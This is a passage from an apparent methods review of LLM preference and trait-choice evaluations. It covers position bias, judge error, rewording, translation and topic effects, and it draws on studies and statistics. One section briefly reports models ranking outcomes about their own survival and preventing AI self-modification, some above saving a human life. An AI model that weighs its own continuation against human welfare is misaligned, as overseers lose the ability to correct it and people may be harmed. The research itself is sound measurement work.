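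The bias can also change direction. Qwen 3 8B favored the first option in a set of pairs that Buchanan and Foster had selected for statistical efficiency (b = 0.30), but the second option in pairs drawn at random (b ≈ −0.99). Ten random draws gave nearly the same value, with a standard deviation of 0.035. So an estimate can be repeatable and still depend on how the researchers chose the pairs.

### Models that answer by position

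Won, Jang and Kim (2026), in *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, found models whose answers to some questions did not depend on the content. They gave nine models from five developers 18 dilemmas between values, such as candor against care, and asked for a one-letter answer. Each model answered each dilemma 40 times, 20 times with the options in each order. They called a dilemma position-locked if the model's most frequent letter was the same in both orders.

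In one dilemma, Claude Opus 4.8 answered B in all 20 trials with the options in one order and in all 20 with the order reversed, so its support for each side was exactly 50%, the same as a perfectly balanced model's. DeepSeek V4 Flash was locked on all 18 dilemmas, Opus 4.8 on 11 and Claude Sonnet 5 on nine. The other six models were each locked on between zero and four.

Some of this could be chance. If a model is indifferent, each letter has a 41.2% chance of winning a majority of 20 answers, and the remaining probability is a tie. The same letter would therefore win in both orders with probability 2 × 0.412², or 33.9%, about six dilemmas in 18. Won and colleagues conclude that the lock is established for DeepSeek and Opus but not for Sonnet.

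They then retested the three models by querying them directly through the developers' programming interfaces (APIs). The original tests had used Anthropic's command-line program for subscribers to query Opus and Sonnet, and an agent program that restricted the model's reasoning to query DeepSeek.

| Model | Locked dilemmas in the original program | Direct access, no reasoning | Direct access, reasoning enabled |
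|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61% | 39% | 22% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 50% | 28% | 17% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 100% | no usable answers | 22% |

The program's hidden instructions may partly explain the difference. When Won and colleagues accessed Opus directly and added a typical agent system prompt, its choice rates moved by 17 percentage points on average, and its refusals to pick a letter fell from 85 in 720 trials to none. Opus 4.8 has no temperature setting, so temperature cannot explain this. However, the added prompt did not reproduce the choices Opus had made in the subscriber program, so the exact cause there remains unknown.

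Reasoning can make order bias worse. When Buchanan and Foster asked four small open models to explain their reasoning before choosing, the bias grew in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the advantage of the first position rose from about 30 to 456 Elo points. Reasoning also made the models respond more strongly to expected returns, but the bias grew faster than that response in every model. These models were older and much smaller than the ones Won and colleagues retested, which may explain the difference.

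It is unclear how far any of this applies to trait choices. A trait-choice test asks for a full reply instead of a letter, and nobody appears to have published a version with order swaps. If a model always chose the first trait in some pairs, and the test listed the traits in random order, each trait would win about half of those matches, which would pull its score toward 1000. This could also be why some of the models that Krishna and colleagues tested had tightly bunched scores. If their public data include the order of the traits, anyone could check how often the first trait won. With 10,256 trials per model, an unbiased model should choose the first trait within about one percentage point of 50% of the time. A result near 50% would not rule out an order bias, because a model could favor the first trait in some pairs and the second in others.

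### Questionnaires with the answers reversed

Jung and colleagues made a broader comparison, using questionnaires instead of pairwise choices. They gave 17 models three psychological tests, on sexism, racism and morality, with five runs of each. They do not report how often answers matched between plain reruns. The closest substitute is a trivial change at the end of the prompt, from "Your answer:" to "Your answer?". They also reversed the order of the answer options, putting "strongly agree" first instead of "strongly disagree", and reworded the questions. The table shows the share of answers that stayed the same, averaged over the 17 models.

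| Test | Punctuation changed | Answer list reversed | Questions reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexism | 92% | 65% | 57% |
| Racism | 89% | 62% | 62% |
| Morality | 88% | 58% | 63% |

Rewording a question can change its meaning, and most models were about as consistent across the two wordings as the 144 people who answered both. Reversing the list doesn't change any meanings, so the drop from about 90% to about 60% is a measurement failure.

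A simple rerun can be misleading. On the racism test, Gemma 3 1B kept all its answers when the punctuation changed but none when the list of answers was reversed. A plain rerun would not reveal this instability, and averaging over reruns would not reduce it. Gemini 2.5 Pro kept 64% of its answers under the punctuation change and 70% under the reversal. Its instability seems to have little to do with the order of the answers, so it would probably show up in a plain rerun and shrink with averaging.

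### Changes in the model or the software

A provider can change a model without changing its name. Lin considers these silent updates the greatest threat to reproducing results. Won and colleagues could check for them only once. Opus 4.8 used its optional reasoning in 127 of 720 trials and, eight days later, in 150 of 717, a difference small enough to be due to chance. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one behavior of one model over about a week.

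The software around the model can change too. Won and colleagues logged three data problems during collection, two of which arose when a program updated itself mid-run. In the third, faulty processing of the answers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a score of 0.11 for how decisively it chose, on a scale from 0 to 1. The score rose to 0.80 when they collected the answers again. They caught all three because they had kept the models' raw output.

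The program used to access a model can also change its choices, even when nothing has been updated, so testing the same model through a different program is not a rerun. GPT-5.5's choice rates differed by less than one percentage point between direct access and one client program, but shifted by about 25 points in another program.

Researchers could separate updates from ordinary noise by running the test twice on the same day and again a month later. If the two same-day rankings correlated at 0.92 but the later one correlated with them at only 0.75, the drop would probably reflect a change in the model or the software, not just noise.

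### What averaging can and cannot remove

Averaging several runs reduces the errors that differ from run to run. These come from the sampling of words, the random choice of pairs and messages, the order of Elo updates and the judge's random mistakes. Averaging four runs cuts a standard error of 29 points to about 15.

Judge errors and order bias make the gaps between traits look too small, and averaging does not fix this. If researchers know the judge's error rate e, they can reverse its effect on a win rate by subtracting e and dividing by 1 − 2e. They can correct for order bias if they have tested each pair in both orders.

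A judge's preference for particular traits is a worse problem because it changes the ranking itself. For the judge that raises "systematic" by 56 points, the typical total error in that trait's score in one run is √(29² + 56²), or 63 points. Averaging four runs reduces it to 58, and a hundred runs only to 56. The agreement between averaged rankings would keep rising toward 1, so the test would look more trustworthy even though the score for "systematic" hardly improved.

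## Rewording the instruction and the trait names

A rerun uses the same wording, so it cannot show how much a trait ranking depends on that wording. A stable preference should survive a paraphrase of the instruction, such as replacing "would most like to adopt" with "would most prefer to take on". Replacing the phrase with "feels most like you" changes the question itself. Researchers can also keep the question and change how the model can answer, for example by letting it decline to choose.

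### The original wordings ask different things

The wordings that Maiya and colleagues used differ in meaning, so different rankings would not show that the test is unreliable. But this assumes that models respond to the difference in meaning. Only a few of the system prompt's roughly one hundred words change, and a model might respond to them arbitrarily or hardly at all.

Asking two versions of each question would help test the assumption. Suppose rankings from two versions of "most like to adopt" correlate at 0.90, as do rankings from two versions of "feels most like you", while rankings from different questions correlate at only 0.60. The difference in meaning between the questions then affects the ranking. If all the correlations are about 0.60, even between versions of the same question, rewording alone changes the ranking.

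If all the correlations were high, that could mean either that the model prefers the traits it already has or that it is ignoring the instruction's wording. Researchers could distinguish between these explanations by asking which trait the model would *least* like to adopt. A model that follows the instruction should produce roughly the reverse ranking.

The instruction to choose "randomly" seems to be a simpler control. If the ranking stays similar, that suggests the model has default preferences that the instruction cannot remove, though the correlation alone can exaggerate their strength. Suppose a model chooses at random in 90% of trials and follows its usual preferences in the rest. A true spread of 100 Elo points would shrink to about 10. With 25,000 trials, the standard error would be about 19 points, and the ranking would still correlate at about 0.46 with the one under "most like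 to adopt", even though the model mostly obeyed.

The spread of the scores is more informative here. It would be about 19 points for a perfectly random model, 21 for the one that mostly followed the instruction and 102 for one that didn't follow it at all.

A model that picks traits at random could still produce an orderly ranking if its usual style shows through whichever trait it picks. Researchers could measure this effect by tossing a coin to choose the trait and telling the model to adopt it. Suppose the judge picks patient for 95% of replies when the model is told to be patient, and for 30% when it is told to be blunt. With a fair coin, patient would win 62.5% of the matches, a lead of 89 Elo points, even though the model chose neither trait.

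The same control can recover how often the model really chooses each trait. Patient wins 95% of its matches against blunt when the model chooses patient, and 30% when it chooses blunt. If patient wins 82% under "most like to adopt", and the model chooses patient with probability q, then 0.95q + 0.30(1 − q) = 0.82, which gives q = 0.8.

### A proper paraphrase check

A paraphrase check needs several wordings that human raters have judged equivalent before anyone sees the results. Otherwise, researchers could dismiss any disagreement between the results by saying that the wordings meant different things. The raters might accept "would most prefer to take on" but reject "would find most useful" because it brings in the user's needs.

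Researchers should then test each wording on the same trait pairs, in the same order and with the same user messages, so that only the wording differs. They should also run each wording twice. The correlation between two different wordings is unlikely to be higher than the correlation between two runs of the same wording, so the repeat runs provide a ceiling for the comparison.

Suppose that ceiling is 0.92 and the average correlation between different wordings is 0.85. Dividing 0.85 by 0.92 gives a corrected correlation of 0.92, so the wordings produce similar but not identical rankings. If the correlation between wordings were 0.91, there would be little sign of a wording effect, because the gap of 0.01 is smaller than the standard error, which is roughly 0.015 for a correlation of about 0.9 across 144 traits.

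The check should cover more of the prompt than the phrase that Maiya and colleagues varied. The opening line, "You identify as the assistant", could also affect the model's choices. So could the labels "Choice 1" and "Choice 2", since changing the option labels reversed many preferences in Oh and Demberg's experiment on moral dilemmas.

Testing five wordings with two runs each, at 10,256 trials per run, would take 102,560 replies from one model, as many as Krishna and colleagues collected from all their models together. A smaller test could use a few hundred pairs and compare individual choices. If the model makes the same choice in 76% of trials across two runs of one wording, and in 75% across two different wordings, the wording hardly matters for those pairs.

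If the wording matters, running more trials with a single wording will not reduce its effect. Suppose each wording independently shifts a typical trait by 30 points. Averaging over five wordings would reduce the shift to about 13 points. The standard test could do this without adding trials by choosing one of several equivalent wordings at random for each trial.

### Near-synonyms as a check on the trait names

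Near-synonyms in the trait list can be used to check the scores. The list includes systematic, methodical and structured, as well as pairs such as academic and scholarly, or practical and pragmatic. If the scores reflect what the words mean, near-synonyms should have similar scores. Researchers should choose which words to compare before looking at the results.

Elo scores suit this comparison better than ranks because traits in the middle of the list have similar scores, so chance can easily change their order. With 25,000 trials, the scores of two equally strong traits will typically differ by about 26 points.

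The gaps between synonyms can also be used to estimate how much of the ranking depends on the particular words. Suppose the typical gap is 60 points. Removing the noise leaves √(60² − 26²), or about 54 points, and dividing by √2 gives about 38 points for each word. If the true scores have a standard deviation of 100 points, their variance is 10,000, and the individual words account for about 1,460 of that, or 15%. This part would be counted as signal in a rerun, because the same words would have the same effect again.

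Similar scores don't quite show that two trait words are interchangeable, because differences against particular rivals can cancel out. For example, "systematic" might do better than "methodical" against "playful" and worse against "concise". The standard test has only about 2.4 trials per pair, too few to detect this. A dedicated test could match "systematic", "methodical" and "structured" against the same 20 rivals, using the same 50 user messages each time. With those 3,000 trials, the standard error would be about 1.6 percentage points for each word's overall win rate and about 7 points for its win rate against any single rival.

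Another test is to match synonyms directly against each other. If two synonyms have equal Elo scores, each should win half of these matches. If "methodical" beat "systematic" 80% of the time while the two did equally well against every other trait, no single scale of preference could describe the results.

Some gaps between similar words would still be legitimate. "Structured" can describe a reply's layout, and a judge can easily spot headings and numbered lists, whereas "methodical" has fewer visible signs. Researchers could give both words the same short definition, such as "works through things in order", in the prompts for the model and the judge. If the gap disappeared, the model or the judge had probably interpreted the two words differently. If it remained, the word itself would be affecting the choice or the verdict.

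### Allowing the model not to choose

The form of the answer can matter as much as the question. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Gap*, tested this on 24 models with 16 values, such as truthfulness, privacy and creativity. They ranked the values in two ways for each model. To find its stated preferences, they asked it to choose between pairs of values in the abstract. To find its revealed preferences, they gave it 3,000 dilemmas and worked out which values its chosen actions favored.

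In the forced format, the model had to pick one of two options. In the expanded format, it could also answer "Equal Preference" or "Depends". Mahajan and colleagues left these neutral answers out of the rankings, then calculated the rank correlation between stated and revealed preferences.

| Stated preferences | Revealed preferences | Correlation between the two rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Forced | Forced | Varied widely between models; about 0.2 for Llama 3.1 405B |
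| Neutral answers allowed | Forced | Markedly higher; about 0.7 for Llama 3.1 405B |
| Neutral answers allowed | Neutral answers allowed | Near zero or negative for many models |

The improvement for Llama is large, even for a list of only 16 values. Two unrelated rankings of that length would correlate at 0.2 quite often, but very rarely at 0.7. The correlation probably improved because the forced format had made many of the choices behind the stated ranking almost random. When models could answer neutrally, every model did so in at least 48% of the abstract comparisons.

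The drop in the last row has more to do with missing data. The Llama models still picked a side in most of the dilemmas, but the 8B Mistral models gave neutral answers to nearly all of them. A ranking built from the few remaining choices is mostly noise, so a correlation near zero does not show that a model acts against its stated values.

The format can also change conclusions about models in general. Across the 16 models with a published capability score, stated and revealed preferences agreed more closely in more capable models when only the stated side allowed neutral answers (a correlation of 0.58). The other two formats showed no clear relationship (−0.2 and −0.04).

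A trait-choice test could allow neutrality by telling the model to write as it normally would if it has no preference, and by letting the judge answer "neither". This would reduce the noise from pairs such as calm and stoic. However, leaving out the neutral trials can make weak preferences look strong. Suppose that in 100 trials the judge picks patient nine times, blunt once and neither 90 times. Counting only the 10 decided trials gives patient a 90% win rate, or a lead of 382 Elo points over blunt. Counting each neutral trial as half a win for both traits, as chess does with draws, gives 54% and a lead of 28 points. Researchers should report how often the model was neutral alongside the ranking.

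Free-form answers and forced selections can also produce different ratings. In one experiment, GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between twelve tasks, ranging from writing a short poem to planning sabotage at nuclear plants. They either replied in free text, which another model read to identify the choice, or had to select an option in a fixed format. Each task's rating was on the same side of "do nothing" in both formats, but the ratings differed in size, and for some tasks the confidence intervals did not overlap.

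The stable signs are weak evidence of reliability, because five of the tasks were plainly harmful and five were benign, and few pairs in a trait list are so easy to choose between. The fixed format also forced a choice, whereas in free text the models often refused to choose between two disliked tasks, which left little data on how those tasks compared.

Software can even record a refusal as a preference. Won and colleagues asked models to answer dilemmas with one letter, and first used a program that accepted an A or B from anywhere in the reply. On one dilemma, Claude Haiku 4.5 refused or hedged in 26 of 40 replies, and the program took letters from its explanations. This made the dilemma look position-locked, meaning that Haiku seemed to choose the same letter whatever the options. The pattern disappeared when they counted only replies that began with a letter. A judge that must always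 name one of two traits can make the same kind of error.

### Reworded questionnaires

Researchers have studied rewording much more thoroughly with questionnaires, which measure how models describe themselves. In *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, Tosato, Helbling and colleagues collected more than two million answers from 25 open models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The models used a 1-to-5 scale to rate 71 statements from two standard questionnaires, one on the Big Five personality traits and one on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism.

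The main test presented the statements in 250 random orders. Another test used 100 paraphrases of each statement, which a language model wrote and two of the researchers checked and improved. Both tests ran at temperature zero, so random sampling of words could not explain the variation.

Even models with more than 400 billion parameters had standard deviations above 0.3 points. This figure seems too small to support Tosato and colleagues' conclusion that current models may lack the foundations for consistent behavior. A model that answers 4 in nine runs and 3 in the tenth has a standard deviation of 0.3. A trait score averages several answers, so it should vary less than a single answer does, unless the answers all change together.

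Paraphrasing significantly increased the variation in the four models with at least 50 billion parameters, but not in the 19 smaller ones. The large models may still be no more sensitive to wording, because the smaller models' answers varied more to begin with, which would make an equal effect harder to see. The variances of independent sources add, so if shuffling alone gives a standard deviation of 0.8, a wording effect of 0.3 raises it only to 0.85. If shuffling gives 0.3, the same effect raises it to 0.42.

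Tosato and colleagues also rewrote statements that made little sense for a language model. For example, "Is depressed, blue" became "Focuses on negative aspects". The answers still varied about as much, so statements about human experiences were not the main cause of the instability.

These figures are probably a poor guide to the size of wording effects in a trait-choice test. The order of the statements mattered because the models answered them one after another in a single conversation and could see their earlier answers. A trait-choice test starts a new conversation for every trial, so it has no such order effect.

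*A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) presented the same questionnaire items in three forms and found that models differed significantly from people in how they understood the items' core meaning across the forms. It argues that a model's personality is a shifting distribution rather than a fixed set of traits. But the study asked both directly and indirectly, so some of the changes may have come from asking a different question.

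### Translation

A translation is a paraphrase only if it keeps the meaning, which is hard to ensure for single words such as "cool" or "organic". Even translating full sentences can change a model's choices. Won and colleagues wrote 18 dilemmas in Korean, then repeated the test in English with eight models, asking each question 40 times.

After the translation, the share of answers favoring a given side changed by about 20 percentage points on average, with individual models averaging between 15 and 26 points. Sampling alone would change the share by about 9 points on average for an evenly split model and about 5 points for a model that chose one side 90% of the time, so the translation clearly had an effect. Each model's majority choice switched sides on two to six dilemmas.

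Claude Haiku 4.5 chose more decisively than Claude Opus 4.8 in both Korean and English. On a scale from 0 to 1 for decisiveness, Haiku scored 0.85 in Korean and 0.98 in English, while Opus scored 0.66 and 0.82. This does not show that either model kept the same values across the two languages.

The prompt's language also affected whether Opus reasoned before answering. When reasoning was optional, Opus reasoned on 562 of 720 English prompts but only 150 of 717 Korean ones, even though the English prompts were shorter. This cannot explain the change in Opus's choices, because Won and colleagues measured that change with reasoning off. But in tests where reasoning is optional, a difference between languages could come partly from how often the model reasons in each.

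Several chatbots also gave different questionnaire answers depending on the language, according to PCWPlus' *Más nyelven más személyiségük van az AI chatbotoknak*, a Hungarian news article from October 2026 about a study in *Royal Society Open Science*. Researchers at China's University of Science and Technology gave a 60-item Big Five questionnaire to GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash, DeepSeek-V3, Ernie 3.5 and Mistral's Le Chat, all now older systems. Each took it 30 times in English and 30 times in Chinese, and Le Chat also took it in French.

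The repetitions make it unlikely that such differences are just noise, but also make very small differences detectable. If a trait score has a standard deviation of 0.1 points across runs, the difference between two averages of 30 runs has a standard error of 0.026. A gap of 0.06 points would then be statistically significant but too small to suggest a different personality, so the size of the gap matters more than its significance.

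Thirty runs of one Chinese translation also test only one wording. A second, independent translation would help separate the effect of the language from that of the translator's word choices. If the results from the two Chinese versions were much closer to each other than either was to the English results, the language would be the more likely cause of the difference.

If the trait-choice test were run in another language, the judge would also have to read replies in that language. A judge that reads Korean less well than English would make more mistakes, which would bring the scores closer together and make the model's preferences look weaker in Korean. Researchers could begin by translating only the instruction and the trait names, and keeping the user messages, the replies and the judge's prompt in English.

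## Changing the topic or the task

Which trait wins depends on the user messages as well as the wording of the instruction. A trait-choice test draws the messages at random, so a trait's score is an average over whatever people asked about. Suppose a model picks methodical over playful 90% of the time when the user wants code and 30% of the time when the user wants fiction. If 70% of the messages ask for code and 30% for fiction, methodical wins 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 72% of the time, a lead of 164 Elo points. With the shares reversed, the same model picks methodical 48% of the time, which puts methodical 14 points behind playful.

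A rerun would not show this, because new messages from the same collection have nearly the same mix of topics. If 7% of the messages in a collection are about code, they will almost always make up between 6.7% and 7.3% of 25,000 messages drawn at random.

### The mix of messages in WildChat

Maiya and colleagues describe their user messages only as random prompts from WildChat. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (2024, *WildChat*) built the collection by offering people free access to GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 if they agreed to have their conversations published. They sorted a sample of 1,000 conversations by type of request. Among the English ones, 61.9% asked for creative writing or help with writing, 13.6% for analysis or an explanation of a decision, 6.7% for code, 6.3% for facts and 6.1% for mathematical reasoning. A ranking based on these messages mostly describes how a model chooses traits when it helps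 someone write.

The shares vary a lot with the data release and the definition of a topic. *Developer-LLM Conversations* (2025) found code in 18.4% of the conversations in a larger release, counting any conversation where the chatbot's replies included code. Gupta, Antoniak and Walsh (2026), in *AI Fiction in the Wild*, put fiction at 34% of the English conversations in the first release, using a broad definition that includes roleplay and "what if" questions. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) put story requests at 10.8% in a later release, leaving out prompts of fewer than 20 words.

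How conversations are sampled matters just as much. Gupta and colleagues found that 2% of the users who asked for fiction produced more than 80% of the fiction conversations. One user started more than 30 conversations about the same time-traveling news editor. When they kept only one conversation per user, the share of fiction fell from 34% to 7.1%.

Sampling one conversation per user could by itself reverse the order of methodical and playful in the example. If 34% of messages ask for fiction and 6.7% for code, methodical wins about 40% of its matches against playful on those two topics. With one conversation per user, fiction falls to 7.1%. If code keeps its share of the remaining conversations, code rises to about 9.4% and methodical wins 64% of the matches. Both sampling rules are valid, but drawing conversations at random describes the model's typical conversation, while drawing users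 at random describes what a typical user sees.

Heavy users also make the trials less independent, because a test may include many versions of the Meredith Lexington story. Sampling at most one message per user would largely fix this.

### The same choice in five writing tasks

Nobody appears to have published separate trait rankings for different topics. The largest related experiment is in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, where Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues changed the task around a pairwise choice. They collected more than 1.2 million choices from Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 3.3 70B, Qwen3 30B, Mistral Small 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

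In the first half of the experiment, the models compared 15 countries on six questions. Four were subjective, such as which country has better vibes or cooler people, and two were more factual, asking which is more democratic and which has a higher life expectancy. The models answered each question as part of writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a vlog script. These prompts opened with a line such as "You are writing a reddit post" and, after the two options, told the model to reason within that task before choosing. A fifth, neutral version contained only the question. Trhlik and colleagues repeated every comparison 20 times in each version, with the countries in both orders. Their main test used only the roughly 80% of choices that stayed the same when the order changed.

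For each model and question, they then compared every pair of versions, for a total of 300 comparisons. In 37% of these, the model's choices differed significantly between the two versions, meaning that a difference that large would occur by chance less than 5% of the time. The share was 40% for the subjective questions and 31% for the factual ones. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most sensitive to the task, with significant differences in 33 of its 60 comparisons, and Llama 3.1 8B was the least sensitive, with 15.

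Llama 3.3 70B was also tested at a different temperature and with a different wording, so the three kinds of change can be compared on one model. The table shows correlations between rankings of the 15 countries.

| What changed | Comparisons with a significant difference | Average rank correlation | Average move of a country |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature | 8 of 150 (5%) | 0.976 to 0.993 | 0.2 to 0.5 places |
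| Wording | 3 of 30 (10%) | 0.985 | 0.4 places |
| Task | 22 of 60 (37%) | 0.924 | 1.0 places |

The 5% for temperature is what chance alone would produce. The run at a temperature of 0.8 is also close to a plain rerun of the main test, which used 1.0, and their rankings correlated at 0.993. This high agreement is not surprising, because each country appeared in 560 choices per ranking, more than the roughly 350 for a trait in the test by Maiya and colleagues.

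Three significant results in 30 could also be due to chance, which would produce at least that many about one time in five. But a second test, which compared each country's rank and corrected for the number of comparisons, found significant differences in 8.9% of cases when the wording changed and 35.6% when the task changed. So the wording probably had a small effect, and the task a much larger one.

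The last two correlations in the table are not quite comparable, because the 0.985 covers all six questions and the 0.924 appears to cover only the four subjective ones, where rankings are less stable. On those four questions, the average correlation between wordings is about 0.980, still much higher than 0.924. With 15 countries, a correlation of 0.980 corresponds to a typical (root-mean-square) move of about 0.9 places, and 0.924 to about 1.7 places. In a list of 144 traits, the typical moves would be about 8 and 16 places.

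The comparison also depends on how much the wording changed. Trhlik and colleagues tried only one alternative wording for each version, with mild changes such as "composing" a Reddit post instead of "writing" one. Their results show that the task matters more than a light paraphrase, but a more thorough rewording could narrow the gap.

The effect of the task does not depend on the models' written reasoning. When Llama 3.3 70B had to answer immediately, the number of significant differences between tasks rose from 22 to 41 out of 60. Its choices also depended less on the order of the countries, which makes real differences easier to detect.

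### How rankings can correlate at 0.96 while most items move

In the second half of the experiment, the models chose between 50 outcomes, such as a nuclear war, receiving $10,000, saving 100 elephants, or averting a death in South Asia. Trhlik and colleagues computed a ranking of the outcomes for each model and task. On average, rankings from different tasks correlated at 0.96. Yet 60.8% of the outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two of the tasks.

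These figures are compatible because a rank correlation mostly reflects the order of items that are far apart. Suppose we divide the first 49 outcomes in a ranking of 50 into seven consecutive groups of seven and reverse the order within each group. The new ranking would still correlate with the old one at 0.96, although 42 of the 50 outcomes would have moved. A cure for Alzheimer's disease would stay far above nuclear war, but most outcomes ranked next to each other would have their order reversed.

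The 60.8% also counts an outcome if its rank differs in any of ten comparisons between tasks. In a single comparison, an average of 21.9% of outcomes moved significantly, and the average move was 2.5 places. Each outcome appeared in 980 choices per task, enough to detect even small moves.

The correlations within groups of similar outcomes are more informative, but the lowest ones should be interpreted carefully. For Mistral Small 4, the order of four outcomes about the model's own survival correlated at only 0.40 between the two tasks that disagreed most. With four items, moving one outcome past two others is enough to produce that value. The 14 outcomes about human life are a better test. Their correlation averaged 0.80 for Qwen and 0.85 for Llama 3.3 70B over all pairs of tasks, with lows of 0.42 and 0.59 respectively. Many of these outcomes differ only in the region where someone's life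 is saved, so they resemble the near-synonyms in a trait list.

Some of the changes are still important. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 was writing a school essay, for six of seven world regions it ranked preventing AI self-modification above preventing one death there. It did so for two regions when writing a vlog script, and for none in the other three versions. This shift would barely affect a correlation calculated over the whole ranking.

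A trait ranking could behave the same way. Sycophantic and foolish will probably stay near the bottom for almost any topic, which keeps the overall correlation high even as playful, poetic and methodical change order above them. Researchers who compare topics should report how far individual traits move as well as the correlation.

### The neutral prompt is also a context

The bare question doesn't necessarily show a model's real preference any better than the four writing tasks do, because the model usually answers it in a particular style too. Trhlik and colleagues analyzed the models' reasoning and found that this neutral version led to formal prose, close to that of the news articles, with more hedging than any other version.

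Trhlik and colleagues re-examined an earlier audit by Kerche and colleagues, which had used bare questions and concluded that ChatGPT favors the richer countries of the Global North. In the new experiment, all five models leaned further toward the Global North in the neutral version than they did on average, and further toward the Global South in the vlog script. On the subjective questions, Llama 3.3 70B's answers ranked countries of the Global South an average of 2.7 places below those of the Global North in the neutral version, but only 0.7 places below in the vlog script. An audit that used only the neutral version would have overestimated the bias in the other tasks.

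The neutral version's ranking of outcomes was somewhat unusual, but less so than the Reddit post's. An outcome moved 2.7 places on average between the neutral version and another version, compared with 3.0 for the Reddit post and about 2.3 for each of the news, school and vlog versions.

No trait-choice test is neutral, because the model must reply to some message. Sending only "Hello" in every trial would remove the variation between topics, but the ranking would then describe how the model responds to greetings. A mix of topics is better, as long as researchers publish it.

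### From countries to traits

Choices between countries are weak evidence of how much topic affects trait choices. The five versions asked for different kinds of text on the same subject, all in English. They may also have changed whose preference the answers reflected, since someone who asks for a Reddit post naming a favorite country may want a typical Reddit user's opinion. Trhlik and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects.

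Topic effects may well be larger for traits, because a trait has to show in the reply. A model can name Brazil as easily in a news article as in a vlog script, but a two-line bug fix leaves little room to be poetic. The judge's tendencies, such as treating numbered steps as a sign of "methodical", may also affect the results more for some topics than for others. Researchers could measure both effects by running the coin-toss control separately for each topic.

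Trhlik and colleagues also ran a smaller experiment that measured personality in free text. Nine models wrote about 100 topics in the same five versions, and automatic classifiers scored the texts for six emotions and the Big Five personality traits. Ranking the nine models on each emotion or trait gave five rankings, one per version, which agreed only moderately. The average Kendall's W was 0.66, where 1 means identical rankings. This is equivalent to an average correlation of about 0.58 between pairs of rankings.

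However, the underlying differences were tiny. The typical text differed from a reference text by 0.3 percentage points on the classifiers' scales, and no Big Five score varied by more than 1.6 points across all models and versions. Trhlik and colleagues interpret this result as a sign that such leaderboards are noisy, not that models behave very differently from task to task.

Other experiments assign a model a personality in its prompt and measure how strongly it shows. *Personality, Role, and Expressive Style in Large Language Models* (2026) varied the assigned trait, the model's role and its style of expression separately. The influence of each differed from trait to trait, so an agent told to be open-minded may show this differently in casual chat than as a salesperson. *Personality Expression Across Contexts* (2026) examines how assigned personalities show in different kinds of conversation.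 Because the researchers chose the traits in both studies, the results concern how well a model expresses a trait in a given setting, not whether it would choose that trait there.

### Claude's values in real conversations

Anthropic has studied which values Claude expresses in conversations with actual users, where the model isn't asked to choose anything. *Values in the Wild* (Huang, Durmus and colleagues, 2025) identified 3,307 values in Claude's replies. Some, such as transparency, appeared in many contexts, while others depended on the task.

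In July 2026, Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages* reduced these to 339 broader values and looked for them in 309,815 conversations where users had given Claude a subjective task. The sample was split evenly across three models (Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7) and the 20 most common languages on Claude.ai, with roughly 5,000 conversations for each combination. A Claude model marked each value as present or absent in each conversation. Anthropic's researchers then derived four scales from the values that tended to occur together, including one from deference to caution and one from warmth to rigor.

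Raw averages would have mixed differences between the models with differences in how people used them. If people mostly brought coding problems to one model and personal problems to another, the second would look warmer even if both responded identically to the same request. The researchers controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values the user expressed. A pooled trait ranking has no such control, although models that answer the same set of messages are at least compared on the same mix of requests.

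After these controls, the models still differed. On the scale from deference to caution, Sonnet 4.6 averaged 0.14 standard deviations toward deference and Opus 4.7 averaged 0.24 toward caution, with the standard deviation measured across individual conversations. If the positions follow a bell curve, a random Opus 4.7 conversation leans more toward caution than a random Sonnet 4.6 conversation only about 61% of the time. Differences between the three models explain roughly 3% of the variance on this scale.

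With about 103,000 conversations per model, the standard error of the difference between two models is about 0.004 standard deviations. A gap of 0.38 is therefore far too large to be due to chance, although a user who compares two conversations might easily get the opposite impression.

Besides the effects of context, the variation between conversations includes randomness in Claude's replies, errors in the labels and details of the request that the controls missed. The researchers removed the average effect of task and topic, so their results don't show how large that effect was.

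Claude's replies also varied by language, leaning most toward warmth in Hindi and Arabic and most toward rigor in English and Russian. Zhao and colleagues found that only 53% of the turns in WildChat were in English, with 13% in Chinese and 12% in Russian. A trait ranking based on these messages therefore averages over languages as well as topics, unless researchers filter by language.

The method has weaknesses. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that the four scales capture about 15% of the variation that remained after the controls. It also reports that Sonnet 4.6 assigned the labels, including those for its own conversations. The researchers checked for language bias with 800 conversations translated into eight languages but could not rule it out. Users also chose which model to talk to, so someone who wants encouragement might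 prefer Sonnet 4.6 and phrase requests in ways that invite encouragement. Controls for topic and stated values would only partly remove this effect.

### A test stratified by topic

A trait-choice test can avoid that last problem because the researchers decide which model answers which message. To stratify the test by topic, they would sort user messages into groups, such as code, fiction, factual questions, personal advice and analysis, and draw a fixed number from each, with no more than one message per user. They would use the same trait pairs in the same order for every topic and compute a separate ranking for each.

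Gupta and colleagues first looked for fiction by searching for words such as "story" and "script", but "script" can also mean a computer program. They then had a language model classify the conversations, and the two methods agreed on only about half of the fiction. The model's labels were much better, and human readers agreed with 97% of its fiction labels.

Ranking traits separately for each topic requires many more trials, because each ranking needs its own set. The table assumes 144 traits, independent trials and win rates near one half. The last column shows how much one trait's score must differ between two topics for a test at the usual 5% significance level to detect the difference 80% of the time.

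| Trials per topic | Appearances per trait | Standard error of a score | Detectable difference between two topics |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 69 | 42 points | 165 points |
| 13,600 | 189 | 25 points | 100 points |
| 25,000 | 347 | 19 points | 74 points |
| 54,500 | 757 | 13 points | 50 points |

Dividing the original 25,000 trials among five topics would therefore reveal only large effects, though these may matter most. In the example, the gap between methodical and playful changes by 529 points from code to fiction, which 5,000 trials per topic would be enough to detect. Finding 100-point differences across five topics would take about 68,000 trials, and limiting false alarms across all 144 traits would take even more.

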